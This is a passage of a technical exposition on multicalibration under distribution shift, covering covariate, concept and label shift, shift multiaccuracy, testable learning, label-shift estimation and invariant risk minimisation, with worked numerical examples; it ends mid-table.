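A density ratio averages 1 over the source, so W is at least 1, and it exceeds 1 whenever the covariates shift. For a set of targets, W must be the largest ratio in any of them. If the ratios have no upper limit, this repair gives no tolerance.

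### What the tolerance means in practice

For an excess error of at most 0.03 with ten prediction levels, γ is 0.01 and m is 10. Wu and colleagues' stated tolerance is then about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. The correction lowers it to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for W = 1.6 and to 4 × 10⁻²¹ for W = 100.

No dataset could confirm such a tolerance. Even before the correction, it corresponds to a K1 of about 6 × 10⁻⁹. An average over n labelled cases typically has a chance error of about 0.5/√n, so reducing this error to 6 × 10⁻⁹ would take more than 10¹⁵ cases. The theorem establishes that one multicalibrated predictor can be nearly optimal on many targets, but it gives no usable sample size.

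LSBoost's own multicalibration guarantee cannot provide the required tolerance either, even with unlimited data. The algorithm's grid has about 2B/α values, so a smaller tolerance α means more levels. If the finished predictor uses the whole grid, the number of levels m grows in proportion to 1/α, and α never falls below the required γ³/(16m).

A more direct argument gives a better bound. Under covariate shift,

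E_T[(f(X) − μ(X))²] = E_S[w(X)(f(X) − μ(X))²] ≤ W · E_S[(f(X) − μ(X))²],

so the excess error on the target is at most W times that on the source. This needs the weak-learning condition only on the source, and H need not be closed under multiplication by the ratio. With the tolerance of 6 × 10⁻⁹ for the source, the excess error on the target is at most 0.03W, or 0.048 for W = 1.6.

Globus-Harris and colleagues also show how to avoid the tiny tolerance. They analyse LSBoost directly as a boosting algorithm and show that, under a weak-learning condition on all sets of positive probability, it stops after at most 2/γ² rounds, which is 20,000 for γ = 0.01. They state that the excess error is then at most 2γ, but their proof assumes that each prediction is the best constant on its level set, which it need not be. Allowing for miscalibrated level sets raises the bound to 3γ, provided H contains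 the constants. The bound of 0.048 on the target then holds without checking multicalibration, but it still assumes that the algorithm works with exact averages.

Large ratios remain a problem. For the target where a rare group has a weight of 100, this argument guarantees an excess error below 0.03 only if the source excess error is below 0.0003. Errors in a group that makes up 0.1% of the source barely affect an ordinary average over it.

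Closure under the ratio is still useful when H fails the weak-learning condition, because a predictor that is exactly multicalibrated on the target is at least as accurate there as every function in H. This follows from the same comparison of squared errors that underlies LSBoost. Suppose the records do show who smokes, with event rates in A of 0.9 for smokers and 0.5 for the rest, but H contains only functions that are constant within A and within B. If 80% of the target is in A and half of A still smokes, predicting 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B adds 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032 to the squared error by ignoring smoking. But no function in H would do better on the target, even if it were fitted to the target's own labels.

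Globus-Harris and colleagues ran experiments that suggest useful accuracy does not require such extreme tolerances. They generated a million points with two covariates and labelled them with a known function. LSBoost, using decision stumps and 500 level sets, closely approximated a surface made of four cones by the time it stopped after 199 rounds. On a more irregular surface, decision trees succeeded and linear regression failed.

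They also predicted incomes from census records of 500,000 people, with incomes capped at $100,000. With stumps, LSBoost had a lower squared error than ordinary gradient boosting over the first hundred rounds. With deeper trees it overfitted more, and gradient boosting became more accurate. All these tests used new cases from the training population, so they provide evidence about the weak-learning condition but not about accuracy under shift.

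### Shift multiaccuracy

All the bounds so far assume that p(y | x) stays the same. Stavropoulos (2026) drops this assumption in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*. The learner has labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases, a setting known as unsupervised domain adaptation. It aims to make few wrong yes/no predictions on the target, and its performance is compared with that of a class C of binary classifiers.

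A predictor f can make yes/no forecasts by announcing 1 with probability f(x). Its error rate on the target is e_T(f) = E_T[|f(X) − Y|], and the rate at which it disagrees with a classifier c is D_T(f, c) = E_T[|f(X) − c(X)|]. Measuring the disagreement requires no labels. Write e_S(f), e_S(c) and D_S(f, c) for the same quantities on the source. Stavropoulos defines the shift multiaccuracy error as

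SMA(f) = max over c in C of [D_T(f, c) − e_S(c)].

If it is small, f disagrees with each classifier on the target at most slightly more often than the source labels disagree with that classifier on the source. The available data are enough to estimate every quantity in the definition.

The name comes from the case without shift. Replace D_T with D_S and call the result MA(f). Since c(x) and the label are both 0 or 1,

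D_S(f, c) − e_S(c) = E_S[(2c(X) − 1)(Y − f(X))].

This is the average in the multiaccuracy condition, with a group function that is 1 where c predicts the event and −1 elsewhere. If C contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, MA(f) is the largest multiaccuracy error in absolute value. The audit-and-correct loop can make MA(f) small using only source labels, with a learning algorithm for C as the auditor.

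Stavropoulos connects this measure to the target error with two inequalities. One uses the discrepancy, the largest increase in disagreement between source and target:

disc(f) = max over c in C of [D_T(f, c) − D_S(f, c)].

For any c, D_T(f, c) is at most D_S(f, c) + disc(f), and D_S(f, c) is at most e_S(c) + MA(f). Subtracting e_S(c) gives

SMA(f) ≤ MA(f) + disc(f).

The other inequality uses the joint error J, which is the smallest value of e_S(c) + e_T(c) that any single classifier in C achieves. Let c* be that classifier. A wrong forecast on the target means that c* is also wrong or that the forecast differs from c*, so

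e_T(f) ≤ e_T(c*) + D_T(f, c*) ≤ e_T(c*) + e_S(c*) + SMA(f) = J + SMA(f).

Neither step assumes anything about how the labels change. If the relation between covariates and labels differs between the populations, J is larger.

### Comparison with the classical bound

The classical bound for domain adaptation is

e_T(f) ≤ e_S(f) + J + disc(f).

Its proof also uses c*, but bounds the source disagreement D_S(f, c*) by e_S(f) + e_S(c*), since two forecasts can differ only where at least one is wrong. For a multiaccurate predictor, this disagreement is at most e_S(c*) + MA(f), so the bound no longer includes the source error e_S(f).

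Suppose the joint error is 0.20, the lowest source error of any classifier in C is 0.10 and the discrepancy is 0.05. The classical bound for a learner that minimises its source error is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.35. The bound for a multiaccurate predictor with the same discrepancy is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, plus its small multiaccuracy error. However, the discrepancy depends on f, so it may differ between predictors trained in different ways.

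A method can have a smaller upper bound on its error and still make more errors. In the two-group population, let C contain the four classifiers that give everyone in a group the same forecast. The best of them forecasts the event for A and not for B, and is wrong for 30% of people. The predictor that assigns 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B is exact, but forecasts drawn at random with these probabilities are wrong for 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of people. With no shift, J is 0.6, so the classical bound for the best classifier is 0.9 and the new bound for the random forecasts is 0.6. Ordinary learning theory guarantees an error close to 0.3 when there is no shift.

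Stavropoulos shows that the new bound cannot be improved for predictions judged against C alone. If the target labels can be anything, the largest possible value of e_T(f) − J is exactly SMA(f). When the target labels follow some classifier c in C, e_T(f) equals D_T(f, c). Since c then makes no errors on the target, J is at most e_S(c). So e_T(f) − J is at least D_T(f, c) − e_S(c), and choosing the c that maximizes this lower bound gives SMA(f).

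Guarding against every possible labelling can conflict with accuracy under covariate shift. Suppose C contains the classifier that always forecasts 0 and the one that always forecasts 1. Comparing f with both shows that

|E_T[f(X)] − E_S[Y]| ≤ SMA(f).

If the shift multiaccuracy error (SMA) is small, the average prediction on the target must therefore be close to the average label on the source. When A grows to 80% of the population, the true rate rises from 0.50 to 0.62, so any predictor with the right average, including the exact predictor, has an SMA of at least 0.12. The exact predictor's SMA is 0.12. A predictor that assigns 0.625 to A and 0 to B has an SMA of 0, although its average is 0.50 and it is 0.3 too low for everyone in B. When they announce random forecasts, both predictors are wrong for 42% of the target. An analyst who has good reason to assume covariate shift should use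 the density ratio rather than try to minimise SMA.

### A learner that may refuse

If the discrepancy is large, the bound may be too weak to justify using the predictor. In testable learning with distribution shift, the learner receives labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases, and it may output no predictor. With high probability, any predictor it does output must satisfy an error guarantee, and it must output one if the covariates have the same distribution in both populations.

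Earlier work on this problem required e_T(f) to be at most J plus the lowest source error in C, plus a tolerance ε. Without shift, that allows about three times the lowest possible error. Stavropoulos instead requires SMA(f) ≤ ε, which implies e_T(f) ≤ J + ε. That bound still allows about twice the lowest error, but a learner that meets the new requirement also solves the multiaccuracy problem on the source. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues recently showed how to convert a multiaccurate predictor into a classifier with nearly the lowest possible error, so the new task is at least as hard as ordinary learning, up to a change in the tolerance.

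The learner may refuse even when the shift does no harm. Suppose every source label is 1 and A grows from 50% to 80% of the population. Under covariate shift, forecasting 1 for everyone would be correct on the target too. But a classifier that assigns 0 to A and 1 to B is wrong for 50% of the source and differs from that forecast for 80% of the target, so the forecast's SMA is 0.3. No other predictor has an SMA close to zero, so with a tolerance of 0.01 the learner must refuse.

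Stavropoulos's algorithm first trains a multiaccurate predictor on the source. It then multiplies the predictions by products of up to ℓ covariates and compares the averages of the results in the two populations. If any of the averages differ noticeably, it refuses. The method works when two polynomials of degree ℓ closely bound each classifier in C from above and below, because matching averages of the polynomials then keep the discrepancy small.

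The required degree determines the running time. A halfspace is a classifier that forecasts 1 when a weighted sum of the covariates reaches some threshold. For halfspaces with d normally distributed source covariates, the degree is about 1/ε² and the algorithm takes time

d^Õ(1/ε²),

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Stavropoulos also proves a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε), where Ω hides a constant, for algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, as gradient descent and many other standard methods do. The earlier lower bound had an exponent that grew only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

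Halving the tolerance ε at least doubles the exponent in the lower bound and roughly quadruples it in the upper bound. The gap between the bounds comes from the conversion to ordinary learning, which turns a multiaccuracy error of ε into an excess classification error of about √ε. This kind of algorithm takes time d^Ω(1/η²) to learn halfspaces to within an excess error of η, and substituting √ε for η gives the exponent 1/ε in the lower bound.

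The number of cases required depends on the Rademacher complexity of C, which measures how well its classifiers can fit noise. To compute it, one gives each of n source cases a random sign, codes the classifiers' forecasts as 1 and −1, and finds the highest absolute correlation that any classifier achieves with the signs. R_n is the average of this value over many repetitions. Stavropoulos shows that if R_n is at most ε, some learner needs n times a power of 1/ε cases, up to factors for the probability of failure. If R_n is above a constant multiple of ε, every learner needs at least about √n cases, provided that C contains the constant classifier 1 and the opposite of each member, and that n is at least of order 1/ε².

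These bounds are far apart. If the complexity falls to the required level only at a million cases, the lower bound is about a thousand cases and the upper bound is a million times a power of 1/ε. The lower bound holds even if some classifier in C predicts every source label perfectly, which would make ordinary learning easy, because the learner must also check the covariates. When all source labels are 1, a learner that accepts has certified that no classifier in C assigns 1 to a noticeably different share of the target than of the source. This amounts to testing whether C can tell the two populations apart, which can require many more cases than learning a good classifier.

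### The joint error

The joint error J depends on target labels, so it cannot be estimated from unlabelled cases. Suppose again that A grows to 80% of the population. Under covariate shift, J is 0.60, and the random forecasts from the exact source predictor are wrong for 42% of people in the target population. Now suppose that the groups also swap event rates, to 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. The source labels and target covariates are unchanged, and SMA is still 0.12. But J is now 0.88, the forecasts are wrong for 58% of people, and the bound has risen from 0.72 to 1.00, which allows any error rate.

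For the same reason, acceptance does not rule out concept shift. If the covariates have the same distribution in both populations, the learner must accept with high probability, no matter how much the labels have changed. Its error bound remains valid because J grows with the change, but the user cannot tell how large the bound has become.

The joint error also complicates methods that reweight the source cases to reduce the discrepancy. Reweighting can make the two populations' covariates look more alike while putting more weight on cases where no classifier in C fits both populations. Stavropoulos points out that J can then increase arbitrarily without the analyst noticing, so he leaves the source distribution fixed and changes the training objective. An analyst with a labelled target sample could estimate J, but could also use the same sample to measure the predictor's error on the target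 directly.

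## Groups that depend on the label

Weights that depend only on the covariates change how common each kind of case is in the source, but not the event rate within each kind. They therefore cannot represent a concept shift, such as the fall in A's event rate when fewer of its members smoke. Representing that shift requires weights that also depend on the label. For members of A, these weights are about 0.86 for those with the event and 1.33 for those without it.

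Wu and colleagues accordingly extend multicalibration to group functions h(x, y). The approximate condition keeps its earlier form, with h(X, Y) in place of h(X). For every h in H,

K2(f, h) = Σ_v P(f(X) = v) · (E[h(X, Y)(Y − v) | f(X) = v])² ≤ α.

The predictor itself still uses only the covariates. The label enters through the audit, which runs on labelled source cases.

### Calibration when event rates change

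Let w(x, y) = p_T(x, y)/p_S(x, y) be the joint density ratio. Within a level set, multiplying the source density by w gives the target density, so

P_S(f(X) = v) · E_S[w(X, Y)(Y − v) | f(X) = v] = P_T(f(X) = v) · (E_T[Y | f(X) = v] − v).

Taking absolute values and summing over v shows that K1(f, w) on the source equals K1(f) on the target. The earlier version of this equation required covariate shift, but this one holds whichever part of the distribution changes, provided the ratio exists. The source error under w is therefore zero exactly when f is calibrated on the target.

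Take the predictor that assigns 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, which is exact on the source, and the target with fewer smokers. In A, the left-hand side is

0.5 × (0.7 × 0.86 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 1.33 × 0.7) ≈ 0.5 × (0.18 − 0.28) = −0.05.

On the target, half of the people receive a prediction of 0.7 when their true rate is 0.6, which also gives −0.05.

Under covariate shift, an analyst can estimate the ratio from unlabelled target cases, but w(x, y) also depends on the target's labels. The analyst therefore has to get it from labelled data on other populations, such as several hospitals, or from an assumption about how the labels change.

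### Theorem 3.1

Say that H covers a target if it contains the target's joint density ratio. Wu and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that if f is α-approximately multicalibrated on the source, then on every covered target

E_T[(Y − f(X))²] ≤ E_T[(Y − g(f(X)))²] + 2√α

for every function g from [0, 1] to [0, 1]. Such a g remaps the predictions, for example by lowering every 0.7 to 0.6. The proof has four steps:

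1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, K1(f, w) ≤ √K2(f, w) ≤ √α on the source.
2. By the equation above, K1(f) is then at most √α on the target.
3. Let η(v) = g(v) − v, which lies between −1 and 1. Expanding the square shows that remapping lowers the squared error by 2E_T[η(f(X))(Y − f(X))] − E_T[η(f(X))²].
4. The first average is at most K1(f) on the target, because |η| never exceeds 1. The last term only makes the reduction smaller, so the reduction is at most 2√α.

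With a tolerance of 0.0001, no remapping lowers the squared error on a covered target by more than 0.02.

Keeping the term that step 4 discards halves this bound. The best remapping replaces v with E_T[Y | f(X) = v], which lowers the squared error on the target by exactly K2(f). Since no gap between a prediction and a rate exceeds 1, K2(f) is at most K1(f), so the reduction is at most √α, or 0.01. Even the halved bound can be far too loose. For the exact source predictor and the target with fewer smokers, remapping improves the squared error by only K2(f, w) = 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005, while the theorem allows an improvement of 0.14.

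Theorem 3.1 needs no weak-learning assumption, unlike the risk bound under covariate shift, but it guarantees much less. A remapping must treat everyone with the same prediction alike, so the theorem does not rule out a large improvement from using the covariates differently. For example, the constant prediction E[Y] satisfies the condition exactly for every target with the same average outcome as the source, however much the rates within the groups change.

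Suppose A and B swap event rates, so that the rate is 0.3 in A and 0.7 in B. The average is still 0.5. The table gives the mean squared errors of two predictors.

| Predictor | Source | Target with swapped rates | Target after the best remapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 in A, 0.3 in B | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

The constant predictor passes and the informative one fails. But the informative predictor separates the groups, so someone who knew about the swap could exchange its two values and get an error of 0.21. No remapping of the constant predictor can get an error that low.

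### Which group functions a predictor can satisfy

The true rates E[Y | X] satisfy any class of group functions of the covariates, because every case in one of their level sets has the same true rate. Wu and colleagues show that this fails once h can depend on the label. In their example, a covariate X1 influences Y, and Y in turn influences a second covariate X2:

Y = X1 + ε1, X2 = Y + ε2,

where X1 and the two noise terms are independent normal variables with mean zero. If the noise terms have variance 1, the best predictor of Y is the average of X1 and X2. Its error averages 0.5 under the group function h(x, y) = y − x2, while the predictor X1 has no error under h at any level of its predictions.

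This h roughly represents targets where X2 is lower for the same Y, as might happen if another laboratory adjusted its instruments differently. If X2 is lower by m, the mean squared error of the average of X1 and X2 rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + m²/4, while that of X1 alone stays at 1. Satisfying h therefore reduces the error on the target only if m exceeds about 1.4.

A general condition follows from calibration. If f is calibrated on the source, v is the average label in its level set, so

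E[h(X, Y)(Y − v) | f(X) = v] = E[hY | f(X) = v] − E[h | f(X) = v] · E[Y | f(X) = v],

which is the covariance of h and Y within the level set. A calibrated predictor thus satisfies h exactly when h and the label are uncorrelated at every level of its predictions. With yes/no labels, this covariance is v(1 − v) times the difference between the average of h among people who experience the event and its average among the rest. At every prediction strictly between 0 and 1, the two averages must be equal.

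Some concept shifts meet this condition for a useful predictor. Suppose the records show which members of A had a scan. Doctors at the source hospital scan the half of A that seems most at risk, and the event rate is 0.9 in that half and 0.5 in the other. Doctors at a second hospital scan a random half, so the rate is 0.7 in both halves. Group B is the same at both hospitals.

| Members of A | Share of A at the source | Weight for the second hospital |
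|---|---|---|
| Scan, event | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Scan, no event | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| No scan, event | 0.25 | 1.40 |
| No scan, no event | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Across A, the weights average 1 both for people with the event and for people without it, so a predictor that assigns 0.7 to everyone in A is calibrated at both hospitals. A predictor that assigns 0.9 or 0.5 according to the scan is miscalibrated at the second hospital, because among people with a scan the weights are 0.78 for those with the event and 3 for those without it. Ignoring the scan raises the mean squared error at the source from 0.19 to 0.21 but lowers it at the second hospital from 0.23 to 0.21.

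Under other concept shifts, no predictor based on the recorded covariates can be calibrated on both populations. In the target with fewer smokers, for example, the groups keep their sizes and only the event rate in A falls, so the event rate falls in any level set that contains members of A.

The function h(x, y) = y is the extreme case. Its covariance with Y is the variance of Y, so a calibrated predictor satisfies the condition for h = y only if everyone with the same prediction has the same label. This is impossible if there is any noise in the labels. The argument depends on calibration, because with yes/no labels Y(Y − 1) is always zero, so a predictor that assigns 1 to everyone satisfies the condition whether or not it is calibrated. Wu and colleagues claimed the result for h = y alone in their preprint and added the constant function in the published paper.

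### The largest feasible class

For a given predictor f, let H_f be the class of all continuous group functions that f satisfies exactly. Proposition 4.1 of Wu and colleagues establishes that H_f is a linear space, since the average of h(X, Y)(Y − v) is linear in h. Their Theorem 4.2 describes its members when f is calibrated on the source. H_f is the span of the density ratios of all targets on which f is still calibrated, or equivalently, on which no remapping improves its squared error. (The theorem assumes continuous densities and a bounded range of covariates and labels.)

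If f is calibrated on a target, it satisfies that target's ratio, and by linearity it satisfies any combination of such ratios. Conversely, let h be any function in H_f. Adding a large enough constant makes h positive, and dividing by the average then makes it average 1, so the result is the density ratio of some target. Neither step affects whether h is uncorrelated with Y within level sets, so f is calibrated on that target. The original h is a combination of this density ratio and the constant 1, which is the source's own ratio.

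So every feasible group function corresponds to a change of population, including functions with negative values, which are not weights themselves. Linearity also extends a guarantee to populations that are not mixtures of those in the data. If w is the ratio for the second hospital, the weights 1 + 2(w − 1) = 2w − 1 are all nonnegative and describe a third hospital. Doctors there mostly scan low-risk patients, so the event rate in A is 0.5 with a scan and 0.9 without one. Any predictor calibrated at the first two hospitals is also calibrated at the third, even though the relation between scan and event there is the reverse of that at the source.

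Adding functions to H protects against more shifts, but fewer predictors satisfy them all. Distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a predictor for the worst target in a chosen set, can easily impose too many constraints. One common set contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a given share of the source. If the share is 90%, the density ratio lies between 0 and 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Wu and colleagues turn these limits into a class of group functions. When the functions depend only on the covariates, the true rates satisfy the whole class. When they can also depend on the label, the class contains both 1 and y, so no predictor satisfies it exactly unless the labels are noiseless.

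Wu and colleagues point out that approximate solutions are still possible, but these may favour uninformative predictors. An adversary that may remove any 10% of the two-group population can raise the exact predictor's calibration error to 0.078 by removing people in A who did not have the event. The same adversary can raise the error of a constant prediction of 0.5 to at most 0.056, so minimising the worst calibration error would favour the constant.

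### Label shift with yes/no outcomes

Under label shift, the density ratio depends only on the label. Write w1 for its value when the event happens and w0 for its value when it does not. With yes/no labels the ratio is

w(y) = w0 + (w1 − w0)y,

a combination of the constant function and h = y. If the event becomes more or less common, w1 and w0 differ, so a predictor that satisfies both the constant and w must also satisfy h = y, which requires perfect prediction. No fixed, imperfect predictor can be calibrated both before and after an ordinary label shift. Label-dependent groups therefore cover the change in scanning policy but not a flu season.

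Suppose prevalence, the overall event rate, falls from 50% to 10%. The weights are w1 = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and w0 = 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Of 100 source cases with a prediction of 0.8 from a calibrated predictor, 80 have the event and 20 do not. After weighting, they count as 16 and 36, so the event rate is 16/52, or about 0.31. In general, a prediction v corresponds to the target rate

v · w1 / (v · w1 + (1 − v) · w0).

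| Prediction that is right on the source | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate on the target | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.68 |

When label shift changes the prevalence, only predictions of 0 and 1 still match the outcome rate. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives the example of a rise in prevalence from 50% to 80%, after which even the best possible source predictor needs correction. A prediction of 0.5 then corresponds to an outcome rate of 0.8.

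The argument applies only to yes/no outcomes. If Y is a score between 0 and 1, label shift can change its spread without changing its mean, and then at least a constant predictor stays calibrated.

### Correcting the predictions

No fixed predictor stays calibrated under label shift, but a simple remapping restores calibration to one that was calibrated on the source. For the exact source predictor, when prevalence falls to 10%, 34% of the target is in A, and replacing 0.7 and 0.3 with the corrected rates lowers the mean squared error by 0.126. The same formula applies within every group, because label shift does not change the distribution of covariates among cases with the event or among cases without it. If the original predictor was multicalibrated for groups that depend only on the covariates, the corrected one is multicalibrated for them on the target.

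The correction applies Bayes' rule. With more than two classes, one multiplies each class's predicted probability by the ratio of its new proportion to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe this formula as well known. They had in mind case-control studies, where researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease, so a classifier trained on the data produces probabilities suited to a prevalence of 50%. Finding the new proportions without target labels is harder, and they compared two methods for doing it.

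The older method uses the confusion matrix, which records how often a classifier gives each answer for each true class. Suppose it answers "yes" for a share t of people with the event and a share u of people without it. Label shift does not change t or u, so if the target prevalence is π, the share of "yes" answers there is tπ + u(1 − π). Solving for π gives

π = (share of "yes" answers − u)/(t − u).

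In the two-group population, a classifier that answers "yes" for A has t = 0.7 and u = 0.3. If 34% of the target belongs to A, the estimated prevalence is (0.34 − 0.3)/(0.7 − 0.3) = 0.10, which is correct. A poor classifier makes this estimate noisy. With 1,000 target cases, the share in A has a standard error of about 0.015, and dividing by 0.4 gives a standard error of about 0.037 for the prevalence.

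Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proved that this method's estimates converge to the true proportions if label shift holds, every class in the target also occurs in the source, and the confusion matrix is invertible (for two classes, t and u must differ). This is true even if the classifier is biased or uncalibrated. The error bound shrinks with more data and grows as the matrix gets closer to being non-invertible. Under the same conditions, the class proportions have changed if and only if the distribution of the classifier's answers has changed, so comparing its answers on the two populations tests for label shift. Epidemiologists had already used a version of the estimator in 1966.

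The method that Saerens and colleagues introduced is an instance of expectation–maximisation (EM), a general procedure for maximising a likelihood when some of the data are missing. It works as follows:

1. Start with the source prevalence.
2. Correct every target prediction by Bayes' rule, using the current estimate of the prevalence.
3. Average the corrected predictions to get a new estimate, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until it stops changing.

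For the exact predictor and the target with 34% in A, the estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.436, 0.383 and 0.340, and eventually reaches 0.10. It falls slowly because group membership is only weakly informative about the label.

Saerens and colleagues needed at most five rounds with a more accurate classifier. They trained a neural network on 1,000 artificial cases, half from each class, with 20 covariates, and applied it to test sets of 1,000 cases with different class proportions. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

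| True prevalence | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with EM | Accuracy with the true prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Both methods underestimated the size of the shift, but the EM correction still recovered most of the lost accuracy. The confusion matrix method may have done worse because Saerens and colleagues estimated the matrix on the network's own training cases, where the network probably made few mistakes. A classifier that is right for 90% of each class labels 18% of a population as positive when the true prevalence is 10%, so the method's estimate of 18.1% suggests that it corrected almost nothing. Estimating the matrix on held-out source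 cases would avoid this problem.

Unlike the confusion-matrix method, EM can give the wrong prevalence when the predictor is miscalibrated. Suppose an overconfident predictor assigns 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B. For the target with 34% in A, EM converges to a prevalence of 0.30 instead of 0.10, while a confusion matrix from held-out cases still gives 0.10. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) proves that canonical calibration is enough for the maximum-likelihood estimate to converge to the truth. Canonical calibration requires the whole list of class probabilities to be right on average among cases that receive the same list. With more than two classes, checking each class separately is not enough. For yes/no outcomes, canonical calibration is just ordinary calibration, which a multicalibrated predictor already has on the source if H contains the constant function. *Robust Label Shift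 Quantification* (2025) also treats calibration as crucial to the maximum-likelihood method.

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) report in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that EM with a suitable recalibration step has performed best in earlier comparisons. They propose a method that needs less calibration. It treats the classifier's most confident predictions as labels and computes the class proportions among them. It then takes the other cases in order of confidence, correcting each prediction by Bayes' rule and updating the proportions as it goes. It outperformed EM on two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. But they assume an accurate classifier, and the method counts only each case's most likely label. In the two-group population, it would count everyone in group A as having the event and estimate a prevalence of 34%.

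*Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) develops a Bayesian version of the confusion-matrix method that also estimates uncertainty. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) handles changes over time by estimating class proportions online and reweighting a trained classifier's output. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) combines ordinary recalibration with a label-shift correction for cases where the original predictor is also miscalibrated on the source.

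An analyst can also use estimated class proportions to measure calibration on the target without target labels. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) do this in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* by reweighting labelled source cases. Like label-dependent multicalibration, their method relies on the fact that the calibration error on the target equals the source error weighted by the joint density ratio. Under label shift, this ratio takes only one value per class, so unlabelled target cases are enough to estimate it.

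All of these methods assume label shift, and unlabelled data may not be enough to check that assumption. In the two-group population, we learn from the unlabelled target cases only that 34% of people belong to A. This is consistent with label shift and a prevalence of 10%. It is equally consistent with covariate shift, where group A is smaller but event rates within each group are unchanged, which gives a prevalence of 0.34 × 0.7 + 0.66 × 0.3, or 43.6%. Lipton and colleagues suggest using causal knowledge to choose between the two, with label shift plausible when the label causes the covariates, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift plausible when the covariates cause the label. If the causal direction is unclear, labels for about 30 randomly chosen target cases would usually be enough to tell 10% from 43.6%.

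## Calibration in every environment and invariant prediction

The corrections for label shift need data from the target population. When the target is unknown, an analyst may still have labelled data from several other populations, called environments, such as different hospitals, regions or years. Comparing environments can reveal which patterns are stable. Suppose that among patients with a prediction of 0.9, 85% are ill at one hospital and 95% at another. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, treat such a gap as a sign that the predictor relies on spurious variables, which are inputs whose relation to the label changes between environments.

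### An example with one spurious variable

Wu and colleagues give an example with ten inputs. Nine of them, S1 to S9, are causes of the outcome. They are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The outcome is their sum plus noise with standard deviation 0.5:

Y = S1 + S2 + … + S9 + noise.

The tenth input, V, is an effect of the outcome Y. It equals aY plus noise with standard deviation 0.1, where a is 1.25 in one training environment, 0.75 in the other and −1 in the test environment.

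The sum of the nine causes predicts Y with a root mean square error of 0.5 in every environment. Using V itself as the prediction gives an error of 0.77 in both training environments. In the test environment, V is close to −Y, so the prediction is wrong by about 2Y and the error is 6.1.

An analyst would normally run a regression on all ten inputs. With equal amounts of data from the two training environments, the regression gives each cause a coefficient of 0.70 and V a coefficient of 0.30. This lowers the training error from 0.50 to 0.42, because V contains information about the noise in Y that the causes don't. But it raises the test error to 1.90.

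| Predictor | Error, a = 1.25 | Error, a = 0.75 | Error, a = −1 | Average Y when the prediction is 3 (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the causes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 |
| V itself | 0.77 | 0.77 | 6.08 | 2.4, 4.0, −3.0 |
| Regression on all ten inputs | 0.39 | 0.45 | 1.90 | 2.8, 3.3, 7.2 |

The last column shows that the regression is already miscalibrated in each training environment. When it predicts 3, the outcome averages 2.8 in one environment and 3.3 in the other. These errors nearly cancel in the pooled data, so a calibration check that ignores the environments would miss them.

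### Invariant risk minimisation

In 2019, Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou and two colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method for this problem. It searches for a representation Φ(X), a summary of the inputs, for which the same mapping from Φ to a prediction is best in every environment. With squared error, the best mapping is E[Y | Φ], so this average must be the same function of Φ everywhere. The sum of the causes meets this condition because the best prediction from it is the sum itself in all three environments. V does not meet it, because the best prediction from V is about 0.80V in one training environment and 1.33V in the other.

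The idea comes from causal reasoning. If the outcome depends on its causes in the same way in every environment, a representation built from those causes has a stable relation to the outcome, even when the causes become more or less common.

Arjovsky and his colleagues found the exact problem too hard to optimise, so they replaced it with a penalty known as IRMv1. Multiply the prediction f by a number w and ask whether changing w slightly from 1 would lower the loss in environment e. The penalty is the squared slope of the loss at w = 1, added up over the environments. For squared error the slope is

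−2 E_e[f(X)(Y − f(X))],

where E_e is an average over environment e. The penalty is therefore zero when the prediction error averages to zero under a single group function, the prediction itself. Calibration requires the error to average to zero at every level of the predictions, which is much stricter.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues showed in 2021 that the weaker condition can admit spurious variables. Wald and colleagues describe the setting used in that work, a simplified version of a well-known test with coloured images of digits. The digit's class and its colour are yes/no features that imperfectly predict a yes/no label. Suppose the class matches the label in 90% of cases in every environment, while the colour matches it in 95% and 85% of cases in the two training environments but only 10% in the test environment.

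A predictor might assign probability 0.978 to the label matching the digit when the colour agrees with the digit, and 0.647 when it does not.

| Case | Predicted probability that the label matches the digit | True rate, colour 95% reliable | True rate, colour 85% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with the digit | 0.978 | 0.994 | 0.981 |
| Colour disagrees | 0.647 | 0.321 | 0.614 |

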